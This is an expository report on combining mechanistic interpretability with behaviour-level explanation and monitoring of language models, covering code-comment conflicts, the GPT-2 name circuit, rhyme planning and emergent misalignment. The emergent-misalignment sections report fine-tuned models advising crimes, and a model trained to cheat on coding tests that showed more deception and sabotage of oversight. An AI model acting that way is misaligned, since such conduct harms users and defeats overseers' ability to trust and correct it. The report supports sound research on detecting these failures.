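# Relating mechanistic interpretability to behaviour-level explanation and monitoring of AI models

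## What the two kinds of explanation are, and what combining them could mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers read the numbers a model computes between input and output, change some of them, and observe the effect on the output. Behaviour-level explanation is older and takes less work. The researcher varies only the input, records the output and describes the pattern. Most work of both kinds now concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding tools. Developers design how these models learn but not what they learn, so both kinds of explanation have to start from the finished model. Many researchers want to combine the two, both to understand why models fail and to catch failures as they happen.

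### One coding error, explained twice

Suppose a short Python function checks whether a number is even, but a comment above it contains the word "odd". The comment has no effect when the program runs, so the function returns True for the input 4. A language model asked to predict the output may well answer False.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, built 45 sets of snippets along these lines. Each set had a version in which words and code agreed, a version with one misleading word, and a version with a small change to the code instead. Four models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, predicted the snippets' outputs. Qwen2.5 7B was right 77.8% of the time when words and code agreed and 35.6% when only the word had changed. Across all four models and both kinds of conflict, accuracy fell by 39.7 percentage points on average, and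 many of the wrong answers were the ones the misleading cue implied.

This is already an explanation from outside. Put the right word back and roughly two thirds of Qwen's errors go away, and nobody had to open the model to find that out. More changes to the input can sharpen the explanation. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed variables and functions in ways that left the program's operation untouched, then had models choose which of two descriptions fitted the code. With neutral placeholders such as "var0", GPT-4o-mini scored 98.98%, the same as with the original names. With names taken from an unrelated program, whose description was the other option, it scored 76.11%. For this model, then, missing names did no harm and wrong names did a good deal, which suggests that the meaning of the names pulls the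 answer. (The older GPT-3.5-turbo lost 11 points to the placeholders alone, so the separation is less clean there.)

Shen and colleagues also found a case where the explanation doesn't apply. They asked models to identify a variable's type (such as number or list) in 317 cases where the nearby code determined the type. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most about three points, with no statistically significant loss.

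A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates step by step. The list at one token and one layer is called an activation. The main experimental technique for explaining a model from inside is activation patching. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation overwritten by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from Rome to Paris, the copied activation carried enough information to produce the change.

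Abdelsalam and colleagues did this with their code snippets, one token and one layer at a time. Their score for each patch is in essence

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{destination}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{destination}}}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers one candidate answer to the other. The source is the run that supplies the activation and the destination is the run that receives it. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it moved the preference all the way. At the changed word the best scores came around layer 2, with a median of 1.01. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, they came around layers 23 to 26 (the models have 28 or 32), with a median of 1.00. In between, around layers 10 and 11, a few other tokens reached a median of 0.52. Abdelsalam and colleagues call these carrier tokens. In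 one Qwen example the carrier was the "0" in the code's own test for evenness.

The high scores at the two ends are almost guaranteed. The prompts differ only at the changed word, so swapping its activation in the first layers is nearly the same as swapping the word, and the last token's final activation directly determines the output. The main finding is the carriers, which suggest that the misleading meaning reaches particular pieces of the program on its way to the answer. Patching locates that information but doesn't show which parts of the network move it there or why it so often outweighs the code.

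### Behaviour and mechanism

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines both kinds of explanation. It writes a model as a function $f_\theta$ from inputs to outputs, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. In behavioural study, researchers treat the model as a black box and examine pairs $(x, f_\theta(x))$ for inputs $x$ in a finite test set $D$. In mechanistic study, they examine the activations and weights that produce those outputs. The survey also requires mechanistic work to make causal claims, so researchers must intervene by deliberately changing an internal state and measuring the effect.

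A statement of behaviour is incomplete without the set $D$ of inputs it covers. For example, "misleading names lower accuracy" holds for matching code to descriptions but barely holds, if at all, for Shen and colleagues' variable types. Extending such a statement beyond the tested inputs is a further claim that needs its own support.

When a system acts over many steps, its final answer leaves out much of what it did. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, define behaviour as the patterns of action that arise between an agent and its environment. Their example is two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. If only the outcome were scored, both would get the same score. Their definition is compatible with the survey's if $x$ includes the whole situation and the output includes the whole sequence of actions. This report uses "behaviour"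 in that wide sense from here on. A behaviour-level explanation accounts for an output by properties of the input, the situation or the model's general tendencies, without reference to internal computation.

As for "mechanism", Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, borrow a definition from the philosophy of science: a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. They also report a common division of labour in which explaining outputs answers "why?" and interpreting internals answers "how?". The coding example doesn't divide so neatly. "Because the comment contained the word 'odd'" and "because the meaning of 'odd' reached the last token by way of the zero" are both answers to why the model got it wrong. They differ in the things they mention, and also in what a person could do with them. (Cognitive scientists often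 use a finer division, the three levels of analysis proposed by David Marr.)

### Tools for reading and changing internals

Individual neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for a concept a person can name. A feature is often a direction in the space of possible activations. Barez and colleagues also require that the pattern predict the presence of the concept and that changing the pattern change the associated behaviour. Casual uses of the term often leave these requirements out.

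A sparse autoencoder is a common tool for finding candidate features. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the standard version training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Here $z$ lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active and $D(z)$ is the rebuilt activation (this $D$ is a decoder, unrelated to the test set above). The left-hand term penalises differences between the rebuilt activation and the original. The right-hand term penalises heavy use of the dictionary, so that most entries stay at zero for any given token. Researchers, or other language models, then look at the text that activates each entry and give the entry a name, which is a hypothesis about what it represents.

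To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property in advance, collects activations from examples with and without it, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. This procedure does not test whether the model uses the information the classifier picks up.

A circuit is a set of internal components and connections hypothesised to carry out one identifiable computation. Researchers test this hypothesis with two kinds of intervention. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value, and patching replaces it with its value from another run. If ablating the circuit damages the behaviour, the circuit is necessary for it. If the circuit still produces the behaviour when every connection outside it carries values from a contrasting run, the circuit is sufficient. Lincroft and colleagues make the general point that intervention shows whether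 a model uses the information that observation shows it represents.

### Explaining and monitoring

A monitor flags unsafe or unwanted behaviour while a model is running. An output monitor reads the model's text or actions, including its chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. An internal monitor reads the model's activations, often through a probe. Both kinds need a signal that reliably accompanies that behaviour, but the people who run them don't need to know why the signal works.

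The coding study's patching results partly explain the errors, but they can't serve as a monitor, because patching needs a matched pair of prompts and a monitor has only the incoming prompt. Someone would have to turn the finding into a detector, perhaps a probe on the carrier tokens, and then measure how often it is right.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring, predicting and modifying behaviour as separate goals, and warns that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a probe may detect deceptive reasoning, but researchers need interventions to check whether this is a false alarm, and further analysis to explain why the model deceives.

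*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) studied the roles that variables play in a program, such as holding the best value found so far. Across five models, probes distinguished variables with a given role from similar ones without it with an average precision of 0.90, where an uninformative score would get 0.50. The team then took directions associated with these roles from sparse autoencoders and added them to the activations of three of the models while they wrote code. This often changed the roles in the finished code, but it often made the code incorrect too. The directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones in producing role changes that kept the tests passing. So although the probes could detect the roles, adding the directions did not dependably control the code.

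The same probes would also have made a poor monitor, because a monitor has to classify each case on its own, using a cut-off. When the researchers edited programs so that a variable lost its role, the probes ranked the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs. But at a fixed cut-off, they still falsely flagged 68% to 71% of the edited versions.

Explanation still matters to monitoring because a person who knows why a signal accompanies a failure can work out when it will stop doing so. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of mechanisms to predict behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. By that definition, a circuit diagram does not provide understanding until it helps someone predict or change something.

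### Three things "combining" can mean

Researchers want to combine the two levels because they have opposite weaknesses. Behavioural tests are quick and cover many inputs, but they can't show that a model lacks a capability, only that it has one. Two models can also give the same answers by different computations, and some models behave well until a hidden trigger appears. Mechanistic analysis offers causal evidence about the computation itself, but it is slow and usually covers only part of that computation. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviours people worry about unfold over many tokens.

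The most modest claim is that each level supplies evidence for the other. In the coding study, the behavioural contrast between "even" and "odd" supplied the prompt pairs needed for patching. An internal finding could also suggest a behavioural experiment. If the "0" carries the misleading meaning, rewriting the test for evenness without a zero might weaken the error, which anyone could check from the model's outputs. Supporting this claim only requires showing that a finding at one level led to, confirmed or corrected a finding at the other.

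A stronger claim is that one formal account relates the two levels. For the coding error, a simple behaviour-level model might have three variables: the answer the comment implies, the answer the code implies, and which of them wins. A formal account would match each variable to some part of the network and require that changing the variable and changing the matching part have the same effect on the answer. This kind of relation is called causal abstraction. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) has a similar aim but uses a different formalism, which requires an interpretation to be grounded in both the model's structure and its behaviour, so that a reader can trace from local parts to global behaviour and back. Abdelsalam and colleagues' patching results do not meet this standard. They show that the activation at the "0" helps to separate two prompts, but not that it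 represents "the answer the comment implies".

The most ambitious claim is that one kind of explanation could replace the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim of specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, and compares the move away from black-box methods to psychology's move from behaviourism to cognitive neuroscience. Anyone with such a specification could in principle derive the network's behaviour from it. Behaviour-level explanation could also replace mechanistic explanation. Barez and colleagues ask whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding if some other method could guarantee that a system is safe. In either direction, the evidence would have to show that one level can do everything the other does, including on inputs nobody has tried. Even then, the replacement might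 be less useful for some purposes. For example, a programmer who wants the coding error to stop is helped more by "fix the comment" than by a list of layers.

These claims need separate evidence because one can be true while another is false. Researchers could find many cases in which circuits and behavioural tests inform each other without finding a formal mapping between them. A mapping that worked perfectly for 45 snippets about Python would not show whether replacement is possible. If replacement proved unworkable, researchers could still use each level to correct mistakes at the other. A monitor that reads both text and activations, and catches more failures than one that reads text alone, shows that the activations hold useful evidence, but not that anyone can combine the two readings into one account of why the model failed.

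## What circuit studies already explain about behaviour

The claim that mechanistic and behavioural explanations supply evidence for each other is the easiest to check, because the search for a circuit has to start from a behaviour. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it, and a metric for how strongly the model shows it, which is always calculated from the model's output. They then change internal components one at a time, keep the ones that affect the metric, and work out what each of those does. A finished circuit therefore includes a claim about behaviour that can be tested on its own.

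### Choosing between two names

The standard worked example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. Researchers still use it, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) does so because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because the names, places and sentence patterns vary in controlled ways.

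Wang and colleagues scored the behaviour by

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. The team generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. The average logit difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

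GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one token's position to another's. A head's attention to a position is how much it draws on that position. To find the heads that mattered, the team wrote a comparison set with the same templates but three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice and no answer was clearly right. They then ran the model on an original sentence while replacing what one head sent to one destination with what it sent there in the comparison sentence, a method they call path patching. If the logit difference fell, the model was using information that travelled along that route.

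The team began at the output and worked backwards. Replacing the direct contribution of any of three late heads lowered the score sharply. These heads attended mostly to "Mary", and the team suspected that they copied whatever name they attended to. When the team tested them on one name after another, the heads' output ranked the same name among its top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so the team called the three heads name movers.

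Path patching identified four heads, one to three layers before the name movers, that direct their attention to "Mary" rather than "John". Replacing the contribution of these four heads shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John". The four heads depend in turn on earlier heads that respond to a repeated name and mainly pass on the position of the first "John", not the name itself. Altering the position information produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the four later heads, while altering the names and keeping their positions produced less than 8%.

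The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Signal, at the second "John", where the first one stands |
| Induction heads | Signal the same repetition by another route, through the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
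| Name movers | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | Push against the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Working from left to right through the sentence, the circuit finds the names, discards any that has appeared twice, and outputs the one that is left. This procedure is already a behaviour-level explanation, since it involves only the sentence and the answer. Someone could think of it without looking inside the model, but they could just as easily think of a grammatical rule, such as giving the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. The two rules agree on all 15 templates, so the original prompts can't distinguish between them.

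The circuit favours the repetition rule, because its early heads respond to repeated names. Wang and colleagues used this to design a harder prompt. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the story, so that both names appeared twice. The answer is still Mary under the grammatical rule, but the repetition rule no longer gives an answer. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

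Neither rule describes the model exactly, since it still got about three quarters of the hard prompts right. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the team had no reason to examine in their original analysis. They concede that someone could have found these prompts by trial and error. Still, a finding about the components led them to a new behavioural test, and the result showed that their account of the components was incomplete.

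Wang and colleagues also proposed three general tests for a circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when the heads in the circuit $C$ run normally and every other head outputs its average value from the comparison set. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference for the whole model.

A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F(M)$ is the full model's score on the task and $F(C)$ is the circuit's. Here the gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's score. The team left all the model's other processing layers, known as MLPs, running during this test. They didn't analyse these layers, although the model can't do the task if all of them after the first are removed.

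A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half the story. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits that each do the same job. Either one alone would reproduce the behaviour. Completeness guards against this by requiring that the circuit and the model stay alike when both lose the same parts:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every subset } K \text{ of } C$$

There are too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for subsets with large gaps found some of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original score. The circuit is therefore incomplete. The subsets with these large gaps mixed heads from several classes in ways the team couldn't interpret.

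The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. A head $v$ passes if there is some set $K$ of other heads such that, once $K is removed, removing $v$ as well changes the score. Every head passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original score.

All three tests rest on $F$, which measures output. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, yet removing random subsets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. Identifying the better account therefore required comparing the circuits with the model when heads were removed, as well as under normal conditions.

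### Planning a rhyme

Research on the two-name task found the mechanism behind a familiar behaviour, whereas work on rhyme started with an open question about behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". This couplet alone can't show whether the model improvised until the last word and then looked for a rhyme, or chose "rabbit" first and wrote towards it.

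The team used attribution graphs. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and kept the original attention patterns. For a given prompt, the graph shows how these features influenced one another and the output. Each graph describes the replacement, which only approximates the original model, so the team treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on the original model.

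The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had begun the poem's second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise. Suppressing both features and adding one for "green" changed the final word, but only when the team intervened at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it. With "rabbit" active, features associated with comparisons led to the word "like", and suppressing "rabbit" produced a different transition that suited "habit". Across 25 other poems, adding a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

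Some of the evidence from these interventions is weaker than it looks, because part of the method guarantees that certain internal effects will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard effects on the model's actual outputs, in this case which word it wrote, "as the most important source of validation", even though they had 30 million named features available.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Either the tool misses some of these features or the model doesn't always plan, and the attribution graphs can't show which. The paper also reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and it presents the published cases as successes rather than a representative sample.

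In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) made planning measurable across 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They split planning into two parts. Forward planning creates an internal representation of a later word, and backward planning uses that representation to choose the words in between.

One of their tests needs no access to internals. They removed the last word from the second line of a couplet and asked the model to complete that line without seeing the first. Every model chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance would predict, which shows that the line's earlier words already favoured the rhyme. Outputs alone can therefore show that a model writes towards its ending, provided that someone thinks of the right comparison.

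The internal test used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. For two rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "sick" and words that rhyme with "pain", the team computed

$$s = m\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

Here each $\bar{x}$ is the average activation at the end of first lines in that family, and $m$ is a constant set to 1.5. Adding $s$ at one token changed the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Using the same method at the end of a question to steer the answer from "eye" towards "heart" made the model more likely to write "a" instead of "an", before it had reached the noun.

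Maar and colleagues found implicit planning in every model they tested, but the mechanism varied. Their results therefore fit a weaker claim better than their description of implicit planning as "a universal mechanism". Steering at the line break, where Haiku's plan is located, had a pronounced effect only in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma3. The other models responded mainly to steering at the last word of the first line. In the Gemma2 model, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets but contributed little to answering questions. "The model plans ahead" describes both tasks well, but different components seem to be responsible for the planning in each.

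### From bad advice to a persona

The third case began with an unexpected behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small dataset of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a behaviour they called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model for the cause of emergent misalignment. They first reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice in several fields. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Another model graded the answers to 44 such prompts, and the misalignment score was the share graded as malicious or as promoting illegal or unethical acts.

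The effect is puzzling because training a model to write insecure code has little obvious connection to making it generally evil. To find which of the model's features connected the two, the team compared its activations before and after the training. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and ranked these by how much their average activation on the 44 prompts had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top thousand and kept the ten that raised the misalignment score most while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. They read the texts that activate each feature and named it only after this selection.

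The strongest feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to user prompts that use role-play to try to get round a model's safety training. The team called this feature the toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed the bad behaviour. Several other features in the top ten were related to sarcasm.

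The OpenAI team used this to build an explanation that draws on both levels. A model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, including bad ones. Training on bad advice reinforces whatever makes bad advice more likely, including a bad character. That character has other habits, so the model also misbehaves elsewhere. The outputs of some models support this explanation. Reasoning models that the team rewarded for incorrect answers sometimes wrote in their chain of thought that they were adopting another persona, such as a "bad boy".

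Later work strengthened the causal evidence for this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, raised misalignment in four openly available models to as much as 62% by steering single features, and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A direction found by examining a misaligned model might still merely describe the result of the training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this concern by extracting the persona direction before any misaligned model exists and comparing its effects with those of random directions.

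Amplifying a persona may not be the whole explanation. Training on harmful data might also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart. To distinguish these possibilities, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes training a model on harmful data while keeping its answers in other personas close to the original model's, then checking whether the assistant still becomes harmful. It also recommends tracking internal measures and the model's responses together throughout training, with harmless training as a comparison.

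The persona features are also worth monitoring. Among the models that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When they mixed good and bad training data, the feature had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, but the misalignment score stayed at zero until bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

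This is impressive as a warning that something is wrong with the training data, but it is ambiguous evidence about the model trained with 5% bad data, which may have been about to misbehave or may have been fine. Another model gives some reason to take the feature seriously. The team trained it to cheat on coding problems, and it also scored zero on the 44 prompts while showing a raised toxic persona feature. Separate behavioural tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight than before. The feature therefore picked up a problem that one behavioural test had missed, but it took another behavioural test to confirm it.

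The OpenAI team acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, had prompts that reliably produced it, and compared the model before and after a short period of training. The search also relied on the misalignment prompts, first to rank the features and then to test them. When the team ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top hundred. This suggests an auditor could find them without knowing what to look for, although the team did not test whether an auditor could then identify which features cause harm under the same conditions.

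### A mechanism is always a mechanism for something

In all three cases a behaviour determined what the researchers looked for inside the model. Philosophers of science explain this by arguing that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon. For example, the valves of a heart are part of the mechanism for pumping blood and its colour is not, but one can only say so after deciding that pumping is what to explain. Philosophers developed this account largely through case studies from twentieth-century biology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* recounts.

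The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for which parts belong to a mechanism. As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* states it, a component's activity belongs to the mechanism for a phenomenon if the component is part of the whole, intervening on its activity changes the phenomenon, and intervening on the phenomenon changes its activity.

Experiments on the two-name circuit link its activations to both the input and the model's behaviour. Rewriting the sentence so that no name repeats changes what the S-inhibition heads do, and replacing the output of those heads changes which name the model chooses. A probe provides evidence only for the link from input to activations.

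In 2017, Baumgartner and Casini raised a logical difficulty with Craver's test, which is that nobody can intervene on a whole and its part independently, since one contains the other. In a language model, any rewritten sentence that changes the choice of name does so through the heads, so there is no way to intervene on the behaviour separately. Craver, Glennan and Povich replied in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021) by changing the test into one about evidence, which they call matched interlevel experiments. That version is enough for interpretability research, where people can always run one experiment that starts from the input and another that starts from a component.

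A harder practical problem is that removing heads can understate their role. When the GPT-2 team removed all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. That experiment alone would suggest that the name movers hardly belong to the mechanism, even though they normally do most of the copying.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use this philosophical account to argue that dividing research into behavioural and mechanistic is "at best, misleading". They acknowledge why people make the division: many algorithms can produce the same outputs, which can make behavioural work seem like an inferior substitute for looking inside the model. They give Bereska and Gavves's comparison with psychology as an example.

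They reply that behaviour is useful to mechanistic research for more than measuring the effect of an ablation. It reveals the phenomena that need explaining, as it did with emergent misalignment. Carefully chosen edge cases and breakdowns narrow down which mechanisms are plausible, and some algorithms leave a recognisable signature in the output. The sentences with two repeated names are one such edge case, and Maar and colleagues test for a signature of planning by hiding the first line.

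This argument is persuasive about method, because it shows that a team that ignored behaviour would do mechanistic research badly. It doesn't show that the resulting explanations are of the same kind, since "the model discards repeated names" and "four heads turn the name movers away from John" mention different things, and either could be true while the other is false.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put more weight on that difference. They defend the Explanatory View Hypothesis, the view that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour in its internal computations, and that the researcher's task is to extract it. They start from the idea that explaining something involves compressing it. Training data inherit regularities from the world, and a model can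 only do well on new data by learning some of them as internal structure. A good explanation of the model should then reveal that structure.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and they cite the GPT-2 circuit paper as a source of the notion. They consider this insufficient and ask for explanatory faithfulness, which compares intermediate steps. If an explanation predicts an intermediate state $s_i$ at each layer $i$, and the model's actual activation there is $x_i$, the explanation is faithful to the extent that $s_i$ closely matches $x_i$ over a stated range of inputs. The GPT-2 results show why someone might want this stricter standard, since the simpler circuit did well on outputs while missing components that the model can use.

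Their definition of mechanistic interpretability sets four conditions for an explanation. It must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network that produces next-token probabilities, not the product built around it. It must be ontic, meaning that it refers to real things, not convenient fictions. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it traces an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect; a correlation or a statement of purpose is not enough. It must also be falsifiable.

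The GPT-2 circuit comes close to meeting all four, apart from the unexplained MLP layers. The persona work does less well on the third. Steering shows that the feature affects behaviour, but not how it leads, step by step, from a question about money to a bank robbery. The OpenAI team says that explaining this may need circuit-level analysis.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition requires model-level explanations, so mechanistic interpretability could succeed completely and still leave part of an AI agent's behaviour unexplained. They write that "though models may think, only systems behave". An agent that uses tools, calls other models or samples several answers and picks one may act in ways that no account of a single network explains.

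Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's implicit explanation is unique, even though people with different goals will want it at different levels of detail. Williams and colleagues disagree, and think that a network may have several good decompositions, each suited to a different purpose. If the explanation is unique, a behavioural score only helps researchers find something that already exists, but if it isn't, their choice of behaviour helps determine what counts as a part of the network.

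### How far a circuit's explanation reaches

Either way, a shared score ties a circuit to the behaviour that was scored, which is often much narrower than its name suggests. Wang and colleagues explained GPT-2 small's preference between two names in sentences from 15 templates, although the behaviour is called "indirect object identification", which sounds like a general part of English grammar.

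The score, a logit difference, compares the correct name only with the other name, so it doesn't measure how likely the model is to output either one. On average the model gave the correct name a probability of only 49%, so about half of the time it would have continued with something else. Replacing a head's output with its average over the comparison sentences has a similar effect. Those sentences also need a name at the end, so the replacement removes information about which name to give but keeps the information that a name should come next. A perfect circuit for this score would therefore explain why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it outputs a name at all.

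Extending the circuit's explanation to new prompts or models requires further evidence. When both names appeared twice, the S-inhibition heads did something the analysis hadn't covered. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, a small set of heads also directly affected the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. To test whether the circuit explains more than the original sentences, researchers would have to keep the same 26 heads in the same roles, run them on different kinds of sentence, and measure how much of the model's preference they still recover.

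There is much better evidence that the persona features apply broadly. They work on varied questions and after training on bad advice in many different fields, and similar features appear in other models. However, their mechanism is understood in less detail, and they look less broad when the behaviour is described more finely. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI replaced their single misalignment score with separate scores for different kinds of bad behaviour, and found that the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors. A sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. Each misaligned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no single feature's effect matched any of these mixtures.

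## Choosing the terms that describe both behaviour and mechanism

In work on rhymes and bad advice, researchers applied "planning" and "persona", words from ordinary talk about people, to attention heads and directions in a model's activations. Using a word this way makes a claim about both behaviour and mechanism. Anyone who hears that a model has a "toxic persona" feature will expect the feature to produce a whole toxic character, but its effects were narrower.

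The same difficulty arises with a sentence that testers of AI models often want to use, "the model knew it was being tested". Suppose an AI agent has a chance to copy confidential files during a safety test but doesn't. The sentence explains that behaviour, and it also implies that something inside the model represented the fact that it was being tested and influenced what it did. How to check this depends on what "knew" means for a network. Some researchers would replace the word with separate claims at David Marr's three levels of analysis. Others would keep it and try to define beliefs and desires precisely enough to find them in activations. Still others would start by studying how the model behaves in many situations.

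### Marr's levels of analysis

Marr, a computational neuroscientist, argued in 1982 that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what a good solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents information and what steps it takes. The implementation level concerns which physical parts carry out those steps. A cash register is one example (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). At the computational level, it adds numbers. Its algorithm might use decimal numerals, starting with the rightmost digits and carrying to the next column, or it might use binary. Its parts could be mechanical or electronic.

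Knowing that the machine adds doesn't reveal which numerals it uses, so each level needs its own research. But findings at one level can narrow the search at another. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes work by McCoy and colleagues that began with the problem language models are trained to solve, predicting the next token. This suggests that a model will do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

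He and colleagues conclude from this that people who study circuits to learn how a model decodes a cipher should look for a process that favours probable text, and may waste time looking for a general decoding circuit. The behavioural result makes "a general decoding circuit" a less plausible description of the mechanism, though it doesn't identify the mechanism.

Many authors therefore recommend Marr's levels as a way to divide labour between behavioural and mechanistic research, but they disagree about who should do which part. Ku and colleagues assign circuits, activation patching and sparse autoencoders to the implementation level, by analogy with neuroscience, and use behavioural experiments to work out algorithms, as cognitive psychologists do. For example, models that process images get worse at finding an object defined by a combination of features as the number of other objects grows.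 They also mix up features, as a person might remember a red square and a blue circle as a red circle. A system that processes several objects at once, using the same representations of colour and shape for all of them, should make these errors, so researchers could draw this conclusion about the algorithm without examining the model's internals.

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, think that experiments with prompts are most useful at the computational level and mechanistic work at the implementation level. The two overlap at the algorithmic level. One of their examples is a small network trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. Researchers analysed the network's internals and found that it used an algorithm that turned addition into rotation around a circle.

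Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, go further and place all of this work on model internals at Marr's algorithmic level, which he called the level of representations and algorithms. Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to study the representations, and circuit analysis to study the algorithms.

| | Behavioural experiments | Sparse autoencoders | Circuits |
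|---|---|---|---|
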